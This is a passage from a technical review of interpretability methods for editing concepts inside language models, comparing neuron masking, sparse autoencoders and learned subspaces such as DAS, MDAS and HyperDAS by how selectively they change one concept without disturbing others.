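| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

(A ReLU autoencoder sets negative feature values to zero, and a Top-K autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest.)

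Every average is below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. The type of autoencoder made a large difference, and Top-K scored higher than ReLU in every comparison. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two. Correlated training data therefore can't be the main source of the side effects, which were already present when the concepts were almost uncorrelated.

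These scores make the interference look worse than it would for any single pair of concepts, because they add up the side effects on every value outside the target's own concept. Seven to nine of the eleven values are outside it, so a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is 40 to 50% of the intended effect. The sum also counts some changes twice, since a shift toward the past tense moves both the "past" and the "present" readings. A side effect 40% as large as the intended effect is still substantial.

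One possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues reported in 2025. But when Mueller and colleagues chose features by their influence on the last-layer detectors, the edits became stronger and, if anything, slightly less selective.

This study's results may not generalise, because both models are small, the sentences are simple, and the edits set features to five times their normal maximum, which may disturb a model more than a RAVEL swap does. Faulty detectors are a less likely explanation for the results, since on unedited text each detector identified its own concept well and did no better than chance on the others.

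### Additive effects and separate components

The effects of the paired edits mentioned earlier added up almost exactly (R² close to 1) at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint, meaning that the features act on separate subspaces and don't interact.

This result was close to guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because they act at the last layer, where the detectors also are, and linear detectors add up whatever changes they receive. The result is more informative for the other two types, which act at a middle layer, because the effects remained additive after passing through the rest of the model. R² also depends mostly on the strongest edits, so it could miss small interactions between weaker ones.

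But neither additivity nor using separate components makes an edit selective. Suppose one edit adds 1 to the first neuron of a layer and another adds 1 to the second. The two edits share no neurons and are perpendicular. If a later layer reads concept 1 from the first neuron and concept 2 from the sum of both, the first edit raises concept 2 as much as concept 1. Applying both edits raises concept 2 by exactly 2, as addition predicts. The interference comes from how later layers read the neurons, so inspecting the edited components wouldn't reveal it.

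Two edits can also disturb a concept together when neither does alone. Suppose a later neuron outputs only the amount by which the sum of the first two neurons' outputs exceeds 1, and feeds into concept 3. If both neurons start at zero and each edit raises one of them to 1, neither edit affects concept 3 alone, but together they raise it by 1. Testing edits one at a time would miss this.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that to establish that two mechanisms are independent, researchers have to make the edits and see what changes in the output, because showing that the mechanisms' subspaces don't interact isn't enough. Joint training that only pushes edits onto separate neurons or perpendicular directions needs the same test.

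### A table of cross-effects

A careful evaluation would measure every edit against every concept, then repeat this for pairs of edits and add a test of general ability. With invented numbers for three steering vectors, the result might look like this:

| Edit | Anger | Fear | French | General test, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Anger | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Fear | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 61 |
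| French | 0.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 60 |
| Anger and fear | 2.6 (2.6) | 2.8 (2.8) | 0.9 (0.1) | 55 |
| Anger and French | 2.0 (2.0) | 0.7 (0.7) | 2.0 (2.0) | 59 |
| Fear and French | 0.6 (0.6) | 1.9 (1.9) | 2.1 (2.1) | 59 |

The concept columns show changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Numbers in brackets are the sums of the edits' separate effects. The anger edit disturbs fear, and the fear edit disturbs anger, but their effects on these two concepts add exactly. Neither edit alone has much effect on French, but together they raise its log-odds by 0.9, a change that appears only in the row for the pair.

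Log-odds are useful because counting changed answers, as RAVEL does, can miss small effects. Two edits might each be too weak to change an answer alone but change it together, which would look like an interaction even if their effects on the log-odds only added up. Changed answers are still worth reporting because users would notice them.

The last column shows damage that no named concept covers. One such test in SAEBench suppresses features related to dangerous biology, then checks the model's accuracy on biology questions and on unrelated subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Karvonen and colleagues could use only one set of questions about the targeted knowledge, because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the others for a drop to mean much.

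Ten edits make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so an evaluator with many edits would have to test a sample of pairs or only the combinations that people plan to use. The choice of columns matters more for judging joint training. RAVEL holds back entities or prompt templates for testing, but training on Isolation already covers every attribute that the test scores. At least one column should therefore be a concept that none of the edits were trained to protect.

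## What can be done with the shared neurons themselves?

The most direct way to edit a concept is to find the neurons that respond to it and change their values. But scaling a neuron or setting it to zero affects every concept whose readout includes it. In the toy layer, halving the second neuron changed the readouts for both French and anger. Lowering anger alone required changing both neurons, in proportions that left the French readout unchanged.

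Editing more neurons makes it possible to hold more concepts fixed. If effects are linear, an edit to 256 neurons has 256 adjustable amounts, which is usually enough to change one readout while keeping 255 others fixed. But the others stay fixed only if the calculation of those amounts includes their concepts.

### Choosing the neurons

Simple methods rank neurons by how they respond to labelled text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared three rankings: how strongly a neuron activates on texts about the concept, how much its average activation differs between those texts and others, and how much weight a trained detector gives it. Zeroing the top neurons damaged other concepts with all three rankings. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for the two classes of film review overlapped by more than 60%. Some of that overlap probably comes from ranking by activation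 size, because a neuron with large activations on all text ranks high for every concept.

The choice of prompts matters too. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to parts of the Python language, such as a "for" loop. The method averages each neuron's activation over generated programs that contain the loop, then subtracts its average over programs in which the word "for" is used differently, such as in a comment. It divides the result by how much the neuron's activation varies on ordinary code. Wilam generates the prompts twice, with different surrounding code, and checks whether both sets pick out the same neurons.

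Anyone who counts the neurons that two concepts share also needs to check how consistently different prompts identify the neurons for a single concept. If two sets of prompts for the same concept agreed on only 70% of its neurons, a 60% overlap between two different concepts would be close to the highest anyone could expect.

### Learning a sparse edit

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, learn both which neurons to change and by how much. Their neurons are the output coordinates of attention heads, not coordinates in feed-forward blocks. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of them. For a task such as naming a country's capital, the method has four steps:

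1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and record how much each neuron's average activation differs between them.
2. Multiply each difference by a gradient, which estimates how fast the score of the correct answer rises with that neuron's value.
3. Start with the n neurons that have the largest products.
4. Repeatedly adjust the set and the amounts to make the correct answer more likely, without ever using more than n neurons.

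The last step is included because neurons interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a system that multiplies two copies of its input. If the input is 1, raising it by 1 raises the output by 3, and raising only one of the copies by 1 raises the output by 1. Making both changes raises the output by 5, not by the sum of 4, so estimates made one neuron at a time miss the extra 1.

On 12 tasks in three models, editing 64 neurons gave average accuracies of 86 to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of task. Without the last step, and with one common strength for all 64 neurons, the range was 53 to 74%. This is good evidence for training neurons together, but these neurons all serve the same task, so it doesn't show whether several concepts should be trained together.

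Ernst and colleagues then applied the method to open-ended writing, using 500 concepts each for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they used 72 texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary outputs from the model. They computed each concept's edit separately. Another language model judged how strongly the concept appeared, whether the response followed the instruction and how fluent it was, and combined these into a score from 0 to 2.

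They examined the 256-neuron edits of the 9B model for the 150 text concepts that scored above 0.75. Although the concepts ranged from musical instruments to past-tense verbs, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of these edits. These 81 neurons therefore make up at least a quarter of each edit on average. Two random sets of 256 neurons out of 100,000 would share fewer than one on average.

Ernst and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons support processes that coordinate how the model expresses any concept. But every edit came from a contrast between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's own, so some of the 81 neurons may instead represent GPT-4o-mini's style. Using GPT-4o-mini texts that lack the concept as negative examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

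The neurons outside the common set seem to be more specific. When Ernst and colleagues grouped concepts by the neurons their edits shared, they got 26 clusters covering 135 of the 150 concepts. Many clusters had a clear theme, such as food and music or legal terms, but one cluster of 14 concepts was a mixture that included sentence-ending punctuation, property ownership and winning competitions.

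The overlap suggests a problem with combining edits, though it doesn't show that they interfere, because the benchmark never measured what an edit did to the other concepts. If most edits push the 81 neurons by similar amounts in the same direction, adding two edits would push them about twice as far as either one needs. Joint training could learn that common part once and leave each concept with its own smaller edit. If the edits push the neurons in opposite directions, adding them would partly cancel them instead.

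### Editing fewer neurons

Editing fewer neurons seems likely to cause less interference. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five personality traits, including openness and extraversion. An earlier method, NPTI, edits about 20,000 feed-forward neurons per trait in Llama-3-8B. Using it to lower openness cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75% to 9%.

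DPN-LE compares activations on 1,000 pairs of texts, one high and one low in a trait. It keeps a neuron only if its average activations on the high and low texts differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations and the raw difference is among the largest 0.5%. In layer 12, between 3,067 and 5,799 of the 14,336 neurons pass the first threshold, depending on the trait. The counts for the five traits add up to 20,675, more than the number of neurons in the layer, so some neurons must pass for more than one trait. About 70 neurons per layer pass both thresholds. DPN-LE adds a multiple of the average difference to each of them while the model runs.

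The method changed about 30 times fewer neurons than NPTI, but it didn't do less damage on every test. (The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the five traits.)

| Test | NPTI, raising a trait | NPTI, lowering a trait | DPN-LE, raising a trait | DPN-LE, lowering a trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | −16.0 | −40.8 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −5.1 | −6.5 | −6.2 | −8.2 |

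A variant that weights neurons by effect size did better than NPTI on both tests. But the comparison favours DPN-LE, because Zheng and colleagues measured this damage at a strength of 0.8, where DPN-LE's average trait score was 8.02 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for NPTI. DPN-LE scored 9.11 in the main personality test, but the fluency scores suggest that this took a stronger edit. Some of the improvement in maths may therefore come from using a weaker edit.

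Neither threshold depends on what else a neuron does. Zheng and colleagues propose excluding neurons that correlate strongly with reasoning, so the selection would take at least one other ability into account. They edited one trait at a time and say that combinations of traits remain unexplored.

### Dividing a neuron by activation range

Another way to protect concepts that share a neuron is to edit the neuron only when its value suggests that the target concept is present. Haider and colleagues do this with NeuronLens, a method they apply to coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the model. They found that a neuron's activations on texts of one category roughly follow a bell curve, and that the centre of the curve often differs between categories. NeuronLens computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations for the target category, then sets the neuron to zero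 only when its value lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ.

Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 2 on texts about sport and 6 on texts about business, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. To erase sport, NeuronLens zeroes activations between −0.5 and 4.5. This removes about 99% of the sport activations and only 7% of the business ones, whereas zeroing the whole neuron removes all of both. If the mean for business were 4 instead of 6, the same range would remove 69% of the business activations, losing most of the benefit over zeroing the whole neuron.

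Haider and colleagues compared the two approaches by erasing each category in turn and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell on that category and on the others. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Dataset | Whole neurons: target | Whole neurons: others | Ranges: target | Ranges: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AG News (4 categories) | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
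| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia (14 categories) | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBpedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Masking activation ranges removed the target almost as well as masking whole neurons, and did less damage to the other categories in every row. The remaining damage was small in GPT-2, which Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned for these tasks. In Llama, which they had not fine-tuned, it was so large that it's hard to call the edits selective. The edits were also very broad, covering half of GPT-2's neurons and 30% of Llama's on AG News.

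Some failures don't show in the averages. For one of the four news categories in GPT-2, masking by range lowered accuracy on the other three by 8.0 points, compared with 2.4 for masking whole neurons. The model's average probability for the correct answer in those three categories fell by 51 points with ranges and 4 with whole neurons. Haider and colleagues nevertheless write that ranges did better for every category.

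How often ranges can work depends on how much the curves overlap. In the 2026 journal version of the paper, Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal but also show a GPT-2 neuron whose curves coincide completely. The curves overlap more in early layers than in late ones.

### Weighing each activation by probability

A range has a sharp edge, and NeuronLens sets it without looking at the other concepts' activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, replace it with a gradual reduction that uses the activations of every concept in the dataset. For an activation x, they estimate the probability that it came from the target concept c, treating all concepts as equally likely in advance:

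π(x) = f_c(x) ÷ Σ f_m(x), summed over every concept m, including c.

Here f_m(x) is how densely concept m's activations cluster around x. Attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP) multiplies x by 1 − π(x) if x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the harder version of the example, with means of 2 for sport and 4 for business, the three methods give these results:

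| Original activation | Zero the whole neuron | Zero the range | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical of sport) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 (equally likely under both) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 (typical of business) | 0 | 0 | 3.52 |
| 5 (outside the range) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

APP removes 88% of a typical sport activation and keeps 88% of a typical business one, although the range includes both. If the two curves were identical, π would be 0.5 everywhere, and APP would halve the neuron's activation for both concepts within the range, so it would be no more selective than ordinary scaling.

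Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target minus the average fall on the other concepts. They also measured the rise in perplexity, to see how much the edits harmed the model's general ability to predict text. In Gemma-2-2B, without a sparse autoencoder, the results were:

| Dataset | Selectivity in points: whole / range / APP | Rise in perplexity: whole / range / APP |
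|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 11.5 / 15.1 / 22.4 | 22.9 / 2.3 / 0.6 |
| AG News | 9.6 / 8.1 / 34.7 | 16.9 / 1.0 / 0.4 |
| Emotions | 3.8 / 3.6 / 5.1 | 17.4 / 0.8 / 0.2 |
| DBpedia | 16.9 / 16.8 / 11.3 | 10.9 / 0.7 / 0.1 |
| Named entities | 13.4 / 13.5 / 7.9 | 23.6 / 2.0 / 0.2 |

Range masking was hardly more selective than zeroing whole neurons, except on parts of speech, but it harmed general text prediction far less. APP was the most selective of the three methods on three datasets and the least selective on the other two. Its low perplexity is an advantage, but part of this could come from making smaller changes.

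Both methods need the concepts' curves to be separate. Fereidouni and colleagues score separation from 0, where a neuron's activations look the same for every concept, to 1, where they don't overlap at all. Gemma's own neurons averaged between 0.31 and 0.41. Sparse-autoencoder features scored higher, at up to 0.71 on AG News, and APP was more selective on them than on the neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Across models and datasets, the separation score correlated strongly with the average selectivity of the four methods that suppress a neuron only partly (r = 0.77).

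These datasets give each text or word exactly one label, so they can't reveal a further problem that arises when concepts occur together, as real ones often do. In the toy layer, the second neuron is 3 for a text that is only French, 4 for one that is only angry, and 7 for one that is both. With a standard deviation of 1, the range for French runs from 0.5 to 5.5. Because 7 is outside that range, both range masking and APP would leave the neuron unchanged on the angry French text, although French contributes 3 of the 7. Subtracting along a direction avoids this problem because it uses both neurons to calculate how much of each concept is present.

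APP nonetheless supports the earlier objection that overlapping concepts require shared information but not necessarily joint training, because it uses data on all the labelled concepts and calculates each edit with a formula. However, it treats every neuron separately, so it can't find a combination of changes whose side effects cancel out.

None of these papers compares neuron edits trained jointly for several concepts with edits trained separately. Ernst and colleagues' method would be the easiest to adapt because it already optimises neurons against the model's output. Its objective could include prompts about other concepts and penalise any change in the model's answers to them. A fair test would give joint and separate edits the same number of neurons and compare them when both have the same effect on the target concept. It would also include APP as an alternative that needs no joint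 training.

### Removed concepts can return

Retraining a model may also undo neuron edits. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the original task.

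In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.03 after the deletion. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.92. The concept tended to reappear in earlier layers, in neurons that had responded to similar concepts. Those neurons then responded to a mixture of their old concept and the relearned one, so retraining made them more polysemantic.

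The retraining data included labelled place names, which makes the quick recovery less surprising. The experiment shows that the model could relearn the concept when taught it again, but not that it would do so during unrelated training. The ranking is also questionable for one of the models, DistilGPT2. Deleting the top half of its neurons lowered F1 from 0.43 to 0.39, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. The neurons ranked highest for place names were evidently not the ones that contributed most to this model's F1.

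A list of shared neurons can therefore go out of date. If a removed concept returns in neurons that hold similar concepts, repeating the original edit would miss it, and a new edit could disturb concepts that the original left unchanged. Anyone editing the model would have to measure the overlap again after any further training.

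## How are separate subspaces learned for several concepts at once?

Editing neurons limits an editor to the network's existing axes, whereas a subspace can combine neurons in any proportions. Several methods learn such subspaces by swapping parts of activations between inputs and training on the model's resulting outputs. They differ in whether training accounts for side effects on other concepts.

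### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and co-workers introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested on RAVEL, it finds a subspace for a city's continent in five steps:

1. Record the Paris activation from a base prompt and the Tokyo activation from a source prompt, as in the swap described earlier.
2. Rotate both activations with the same matrix, so that each new coordinate mixes many neurons.
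3. Replace the first r rotated coordinates of the Paris activation with Tokyo's.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the model and let the model finish its answer.
5. Adjust the rotation to make "Asia" more likely.

The rotation starts random and improves over many pairs of prompts, while the model's weights stay frozen. After training, the r coordinates define the continent subspace. Huang and colleagues learned only the r directions they needed instead of a full rotation, and tried values of r from 32 to 2,048 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

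This training rewards only a successful change to the target. In the earlier worked example, the model reads concept 1 along (1, 0) and concept 2 along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the base activation is (0, 0), where both readouts are 0, and the source activation is (1, 0.5), where both are 1. We want to raise concept 1 to 1 and leave concept 2 at 0. Swapping along (1, 0) gives the activation (1, 0), which raises concept 1 to 1 but also raises concept 2 to 0.6, a side effect that DAS does not penalize. Swapping along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to concept 2's readout, gives (0.4, −0.3). This keeps concept 2 at 0 but raises concept 1 to only 0.4.

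The clean edit would produce (1, −0.75), which no swap of this kind can reach. For every pair of inputs, the subspace must contain concept 1's readout direction to transfer concept 1 exactly, and must be perpendicular to concept 2's readout to leave concept 2 unchanged. Both conditions can hold only if the two readouts are perpendicular. When they overlap, training can reduce one error at the expense of the other but can't remove both. A real answer doesn't depend on an exact readout value, though, so a partial transfer may be enough to change "Europe" to "Asia".

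### Adding the other attributes to the loss

Huang and colleagues extended DAS to multi-task DAS (MDAS). For an edit aimed at attribute A, with k attributes in total, MDAS minimises

L(A) = L_cause(A) + (1/(k − 1)) × Σ L_iso(B), summed over every attribute B other than A.

The first term is the DAS loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give Tokyo's continent. Each L_iso(B) uses the same continent swap on a prompt about another attribute, and falls as the model becomes more likely to give Paris's own value, such as "French" for language. The full loss weights the target attribute and the average of the other attributes equally, so it is a smooth version of the Disentangle score.

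MDAS trains each subspace on several criteria jointly, but it learns the continent subspace and the language subspace in separate training runs. Neither loss includes the other subspace, and no training example swaps both, so MDAS doesn't train the two edits to work together.

Differential binary masking (DBM) applies the same idea to neurons without rotating anything. The neurons here are the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Each has a trainable share s between 0 and 1, and its value after the swap is

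(1 − s) × base value + s × source value.

During training, a temperature setting gradually pushes every share towards 0 or 1, leaving a list of neurons to swap. The single-task version adds a penalty for long lists. The multi-task version, MDBM, adds the L_iso terms from MDAS, again for one attribute at a time. Huang and colleagues found that MDBM generally worked better without the length penalty, because the L_iso terms already discourage swapping unnecessary neurons.

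### Single-task and multi-task scores

The RAVEL results on Llama2-7B (2023) are the closest to a direct test of the argument for joint training. The table gives percentages averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | New entities: Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | New templates: Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
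| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

Multi-task training raised the Disentangle score in all four comparisons. For DAS, as in the toy example, the average rose because Isolation improved by more than Cause fell. MDAS scored about 15 points lower than DAS on Cause, but 23 points higher on Isolation for new entities and 32 points higher for new templates. Sometimes the edit became too weak. On verbs not seen in training, MDAS changed the target attribute only 8.8% of the time and preserved 90.2% of the other answers, so it had little effect on either. Its Disentangle score there was 49.5, below the 51.8 of ordinary DAS.

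The comparison is cleaner for Nobel laureates because DAS and MDAS changed the target about equally often on new templates (50.7% and 51.5%). Isolation rose from 42.4% with DAS to 86.9% with MDAS. For country of birth, Cause was 72.8% with both methods, while Isolation rose from 37.1% to 86.6%. So for these attributes, some subspaces changed the target just as well while affecting the other attributes far less, but DAS, which ignored the other attributes, didn't find them.

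This is good evidence for counting side effects during training, but it comes from a single test run per method and doesn't settle whether the counting has to happen during training. MDAS trains on prompts about the other attributes, which DAS doesn't use, so the extra information could explain the whole gain. Again, there is no comparison with subspaces learned separately and then corrected for overlap.

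### Attributes that stayed entangled

With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. MDAS removed most of these effects and could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues found that all five of their supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is the model rather than one training objective.

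Country and language are also hard to separate in the world, since a city's country largely determines its language. Correlation doesn't explain why latitude and longitude are hard to separate, because they are among the least correlated attributes in the dataset. But both are expressed as a number of degrees, so the model may use the same directions to produce them.

Isolation also depends on the layer. For the country subspace that MDAS found, the Isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, while the Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8. Someone who tested only layer 8 would have overestimated how entangled the attributes are.

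### One network for all the subspaces

With DAS and MDAS, a person must choose which token's activation to edit. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a hypernetwork, a second network whose output specifies the edit. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on the base and source prompts, then selects which tokens to pair and which subspace to swap between them.

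HyperDAS comes closer than MDAS to training all the subspaces together. One hypernetwork handles every attribute of an entity type, and its training examples include both changes to make and answers to preserve. It builds each subspace by reflecting a single shared one. If the rows of R′ span the shared subspace and v is a vector that the hypernetwork computes for the attribute and the two prompts, the new subspace is

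R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)).

A reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so any two subspaces that HyperDAS makes this way share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. A country swap and a language swap can therefore differ only in the remaining dimensions and in the choice of tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors v cluster by attribute, and they take this as evidence that different attributes lie in different subspaces. The clusters show that the network distinguishes the attributes, but the subspaces can differ only slightly. The vectors for latitude and longitude were also very similar, which is consistent with the earlier difficulty in separating those two attributes.

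On Llama3-8B, the Disentangle scores were:

| Method | Average Disentangle score |
|---|---|
| MDAS | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one network for all entity types | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type, same token rule for both prompts | 76.9 |

For cities, HyperDAS scored 70.8% on Cause and 93.9% on Isolation, compared with 55.8% and 77.9% for MDAS. Some of this improvement must come from choosing tokens freely, because MDAS always edited the last token of the name. Extending joint training to all five entity types lowered the average by four points, but HyperDAS needs less memory than MDAS to train on all 23 attributes (about 68 GB compared with 110 GB), even though it needs about 2.4 times as much computation for one attribute.

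### Newer models and answers taken from the model

The MIB benchmark reports DAS scores for newer models. It trains DAS to maximise the same accuracy it reports. On RAVEL, that accuracy also counts preserved answers, so this version of DAS presumably resembles MDAS more than the original DAS. MIB also trains masks that select neurons or sparse-autoencoder features.

Every method so far learns from a list of correct answers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, remove that requirement for most tasks. Their method, PSI, needs a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. The model itself supplies the probabilities. For RAVEL, the rule has two cases:

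- If the prompt asks about the edited attribute, the model should give the answers the probabilities that it would give them for the source city.
- If the prompt asks about another attribute, the probabilities should stay as they were before the edit.

The second case is a useful definition of preservation because it protects whatever the model already does, including its mistakes. Each subspace still has its own training run, as in MDAS.

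Muratore and Mathis tested PSI with MIB's data and scoring. The table gives the percentage of expected answers on RAVEL at each method's best layer. The figures for the other trained methods are MIB's published results.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
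| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| PSI | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |

DAS did best in every column, but the random subspaces show how modest the results are. Swapping a random subspace changes little, which is the right outcome for the half of the prompts that test preservation. DAS beat this baseline by 13 to 23 points and remained far from 100%, particularly for country. (These scores are not comparable with the older Disentangle scores, which cover more attributes and use different prompts.)

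PSI's weakness on RAVEL probably comes from its source of answers. For continent questions, the most likely entry on its list was correct on only 43.8% of prompts, so the training targets were often vague. On MIB's simple multiple-choice questions, where the subspace should carry the position of the right option, PSI scored 92% and DAS 93% at their best layers in Gemma-2-2B. When both were given the same amount of training at one layer, PSI averaged 90.2% and DAS 91.7% over three runs. PSI can therefore train without an answer key and lose little accuracy when the list of answers is short and clear.

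Muratore and Mathis use "jointly" to mean training one concept's subspace together with a controller, not training several concepts together. The controller moves the activation within that subspace to produce a requested answer without a source prompt. On the multiple-choice task, the joint version produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% when the same controller was added afterwards to a DAS subspace.

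Under a scoring rule that considers only the listed answers, training the subspaces and controller together reached 97.5%. Subspaces trained first and given a controller afterwards stayed at about 90% even with eight times the training, so longer training doesn't explain the advantage. But joint training lowered the accuracy of ordinary swaps by 1.9 points. A subspace found by swapping is therefore not necessarily the best for steering, and an editor who plans to steer should include steering in the training.

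### Can the search create the effect it looks for?

Editing a learned subspace may change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally store the concept there. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge this and cite 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, in which editing a subspace changed the output through a normally inactive pathway.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron 1 is 2 for Asian cities and 0 for European ones, but no later layer uses it. Neuron 2 is 0 for every city, but a later layer would produce "Asia" if its value rose. The source activation is (2, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0). Swapping along the direction that weights both neurons equally changes the base activation to (1, 1). The model now answers "Asia" because of neuron 2, which never varies between real cities. A search that scores swaps only by the model's answer would count this one as a success.

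A hypernetwork has more ways than a fixed subspace to score well on both Cause and Isolation without finding any subspace for the concept. Sun and colleagues describe one shortcut, in which the network can detect which attribute the base prompt is about, then make an effective swap when that attribute is the target and no swap otherwise. They prevent this by hiding that part of the prompt from the network. They also penalise edits that spread one source token over many base tokens, and require one-to-one pairs of tokens during testing.

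These precautions rule out some shortcuts, but much of HyperDAS's improvement may still come from finding better places to influence the answer. If a concept has a definite location, reading and writing it should use the same place. Yet the best version of HyperDAS usually read from the last token of a city's name and wrote to the token before it. When Sun and colleagues made the token rule the same for both prompts, the average fell from 84.7 to 76.9, hardly above MDAS.

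Another approach is to test the subspace in conditions its training didn't cover. RAVEL does this with new entities and new templates, but a shortcut could work there too. Muratore and Mathis made a harder test for the multiple-choice task. They trained subspaces on questions with uppercase option letters, then changed the labels without retraining. When both prompts used lowercase letters, the model always chose the option in the source's position and answered with the base prompt's label for it. This is strong evidence that the subspaces represent position rather than particular letters. When only the base prompt used digits as labels, the swap worked less than half the time, although the model could answer such questions. The model evidently relies on something else as well for those prompts.

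An artificial pathway isn't in itself a failure if the goal is only to edit a model, but it can lead to activations that ordinary inputs never produce, which makes side effects harder to predict.

### Learning all the directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions together, but nobody tells it which concepts to separate. The version that Huang and colleagues trained for RAVEL turns an activation h into feature strengths f and then rebuilds the activation:

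f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁), and rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂.

The training loss is the size of the reconstruction error plus the sum of the feature strengths, and the second term encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions. They depend on one another because they reconstruct each activation together, but the loss has no term for concepts or the effects of edits.

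Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on Wikipedia sentences and used a linear classifier to pick the features for each attribute. The autoencoders' Disentangle scores were 48.6 on new entities and 46.8 on new templates, lower than every method in the earlier Llama2-7B table. This comparison puts the autoencoders at a disadvantage because the classifier picked features that predict an attribute, while DBM picked neurons by the effect of swapping them.

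MIB largely removes that disadvantage by training the same kind of mask over neurons and over features from large public autoencoders, but Mueller and colleagues still conclude that the features were no better than neurons. In the RAVEL table above, the features did about as well as neurons for continent and language in Gemma and worse in the other four columns. Learning directions jointly therefore doesn't reliably separate concepts when the objective rewards only sparse reconstruction.

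Editing one concept may change others partly because a single feature can blend several concepts. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Bussmann and co-workers, who trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the feature directions of a finished one. They found an "Einstein" feature that could be rebuilt from directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson instead alternates between training the two autoencoders, so that the second can influence the first.

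The second autoencoder has only 1,800 features with which to rebuild the 20,480 directions of the first, so it succeeds best on directions that are combinations of common parts. The first autoencoder then pays a penalty for each direction w that the second rebuilds well:

penalty = exp(−‖w − rebuilt w‖²/σ²).

The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and about 0.37 for one with a squared error of σ². The first autoencoder can lower its loss by moving a direction away from its reconstruction, but it must still reproduce the model's activations. The two autoencoders are trained jointly, and neither uses concept labels.

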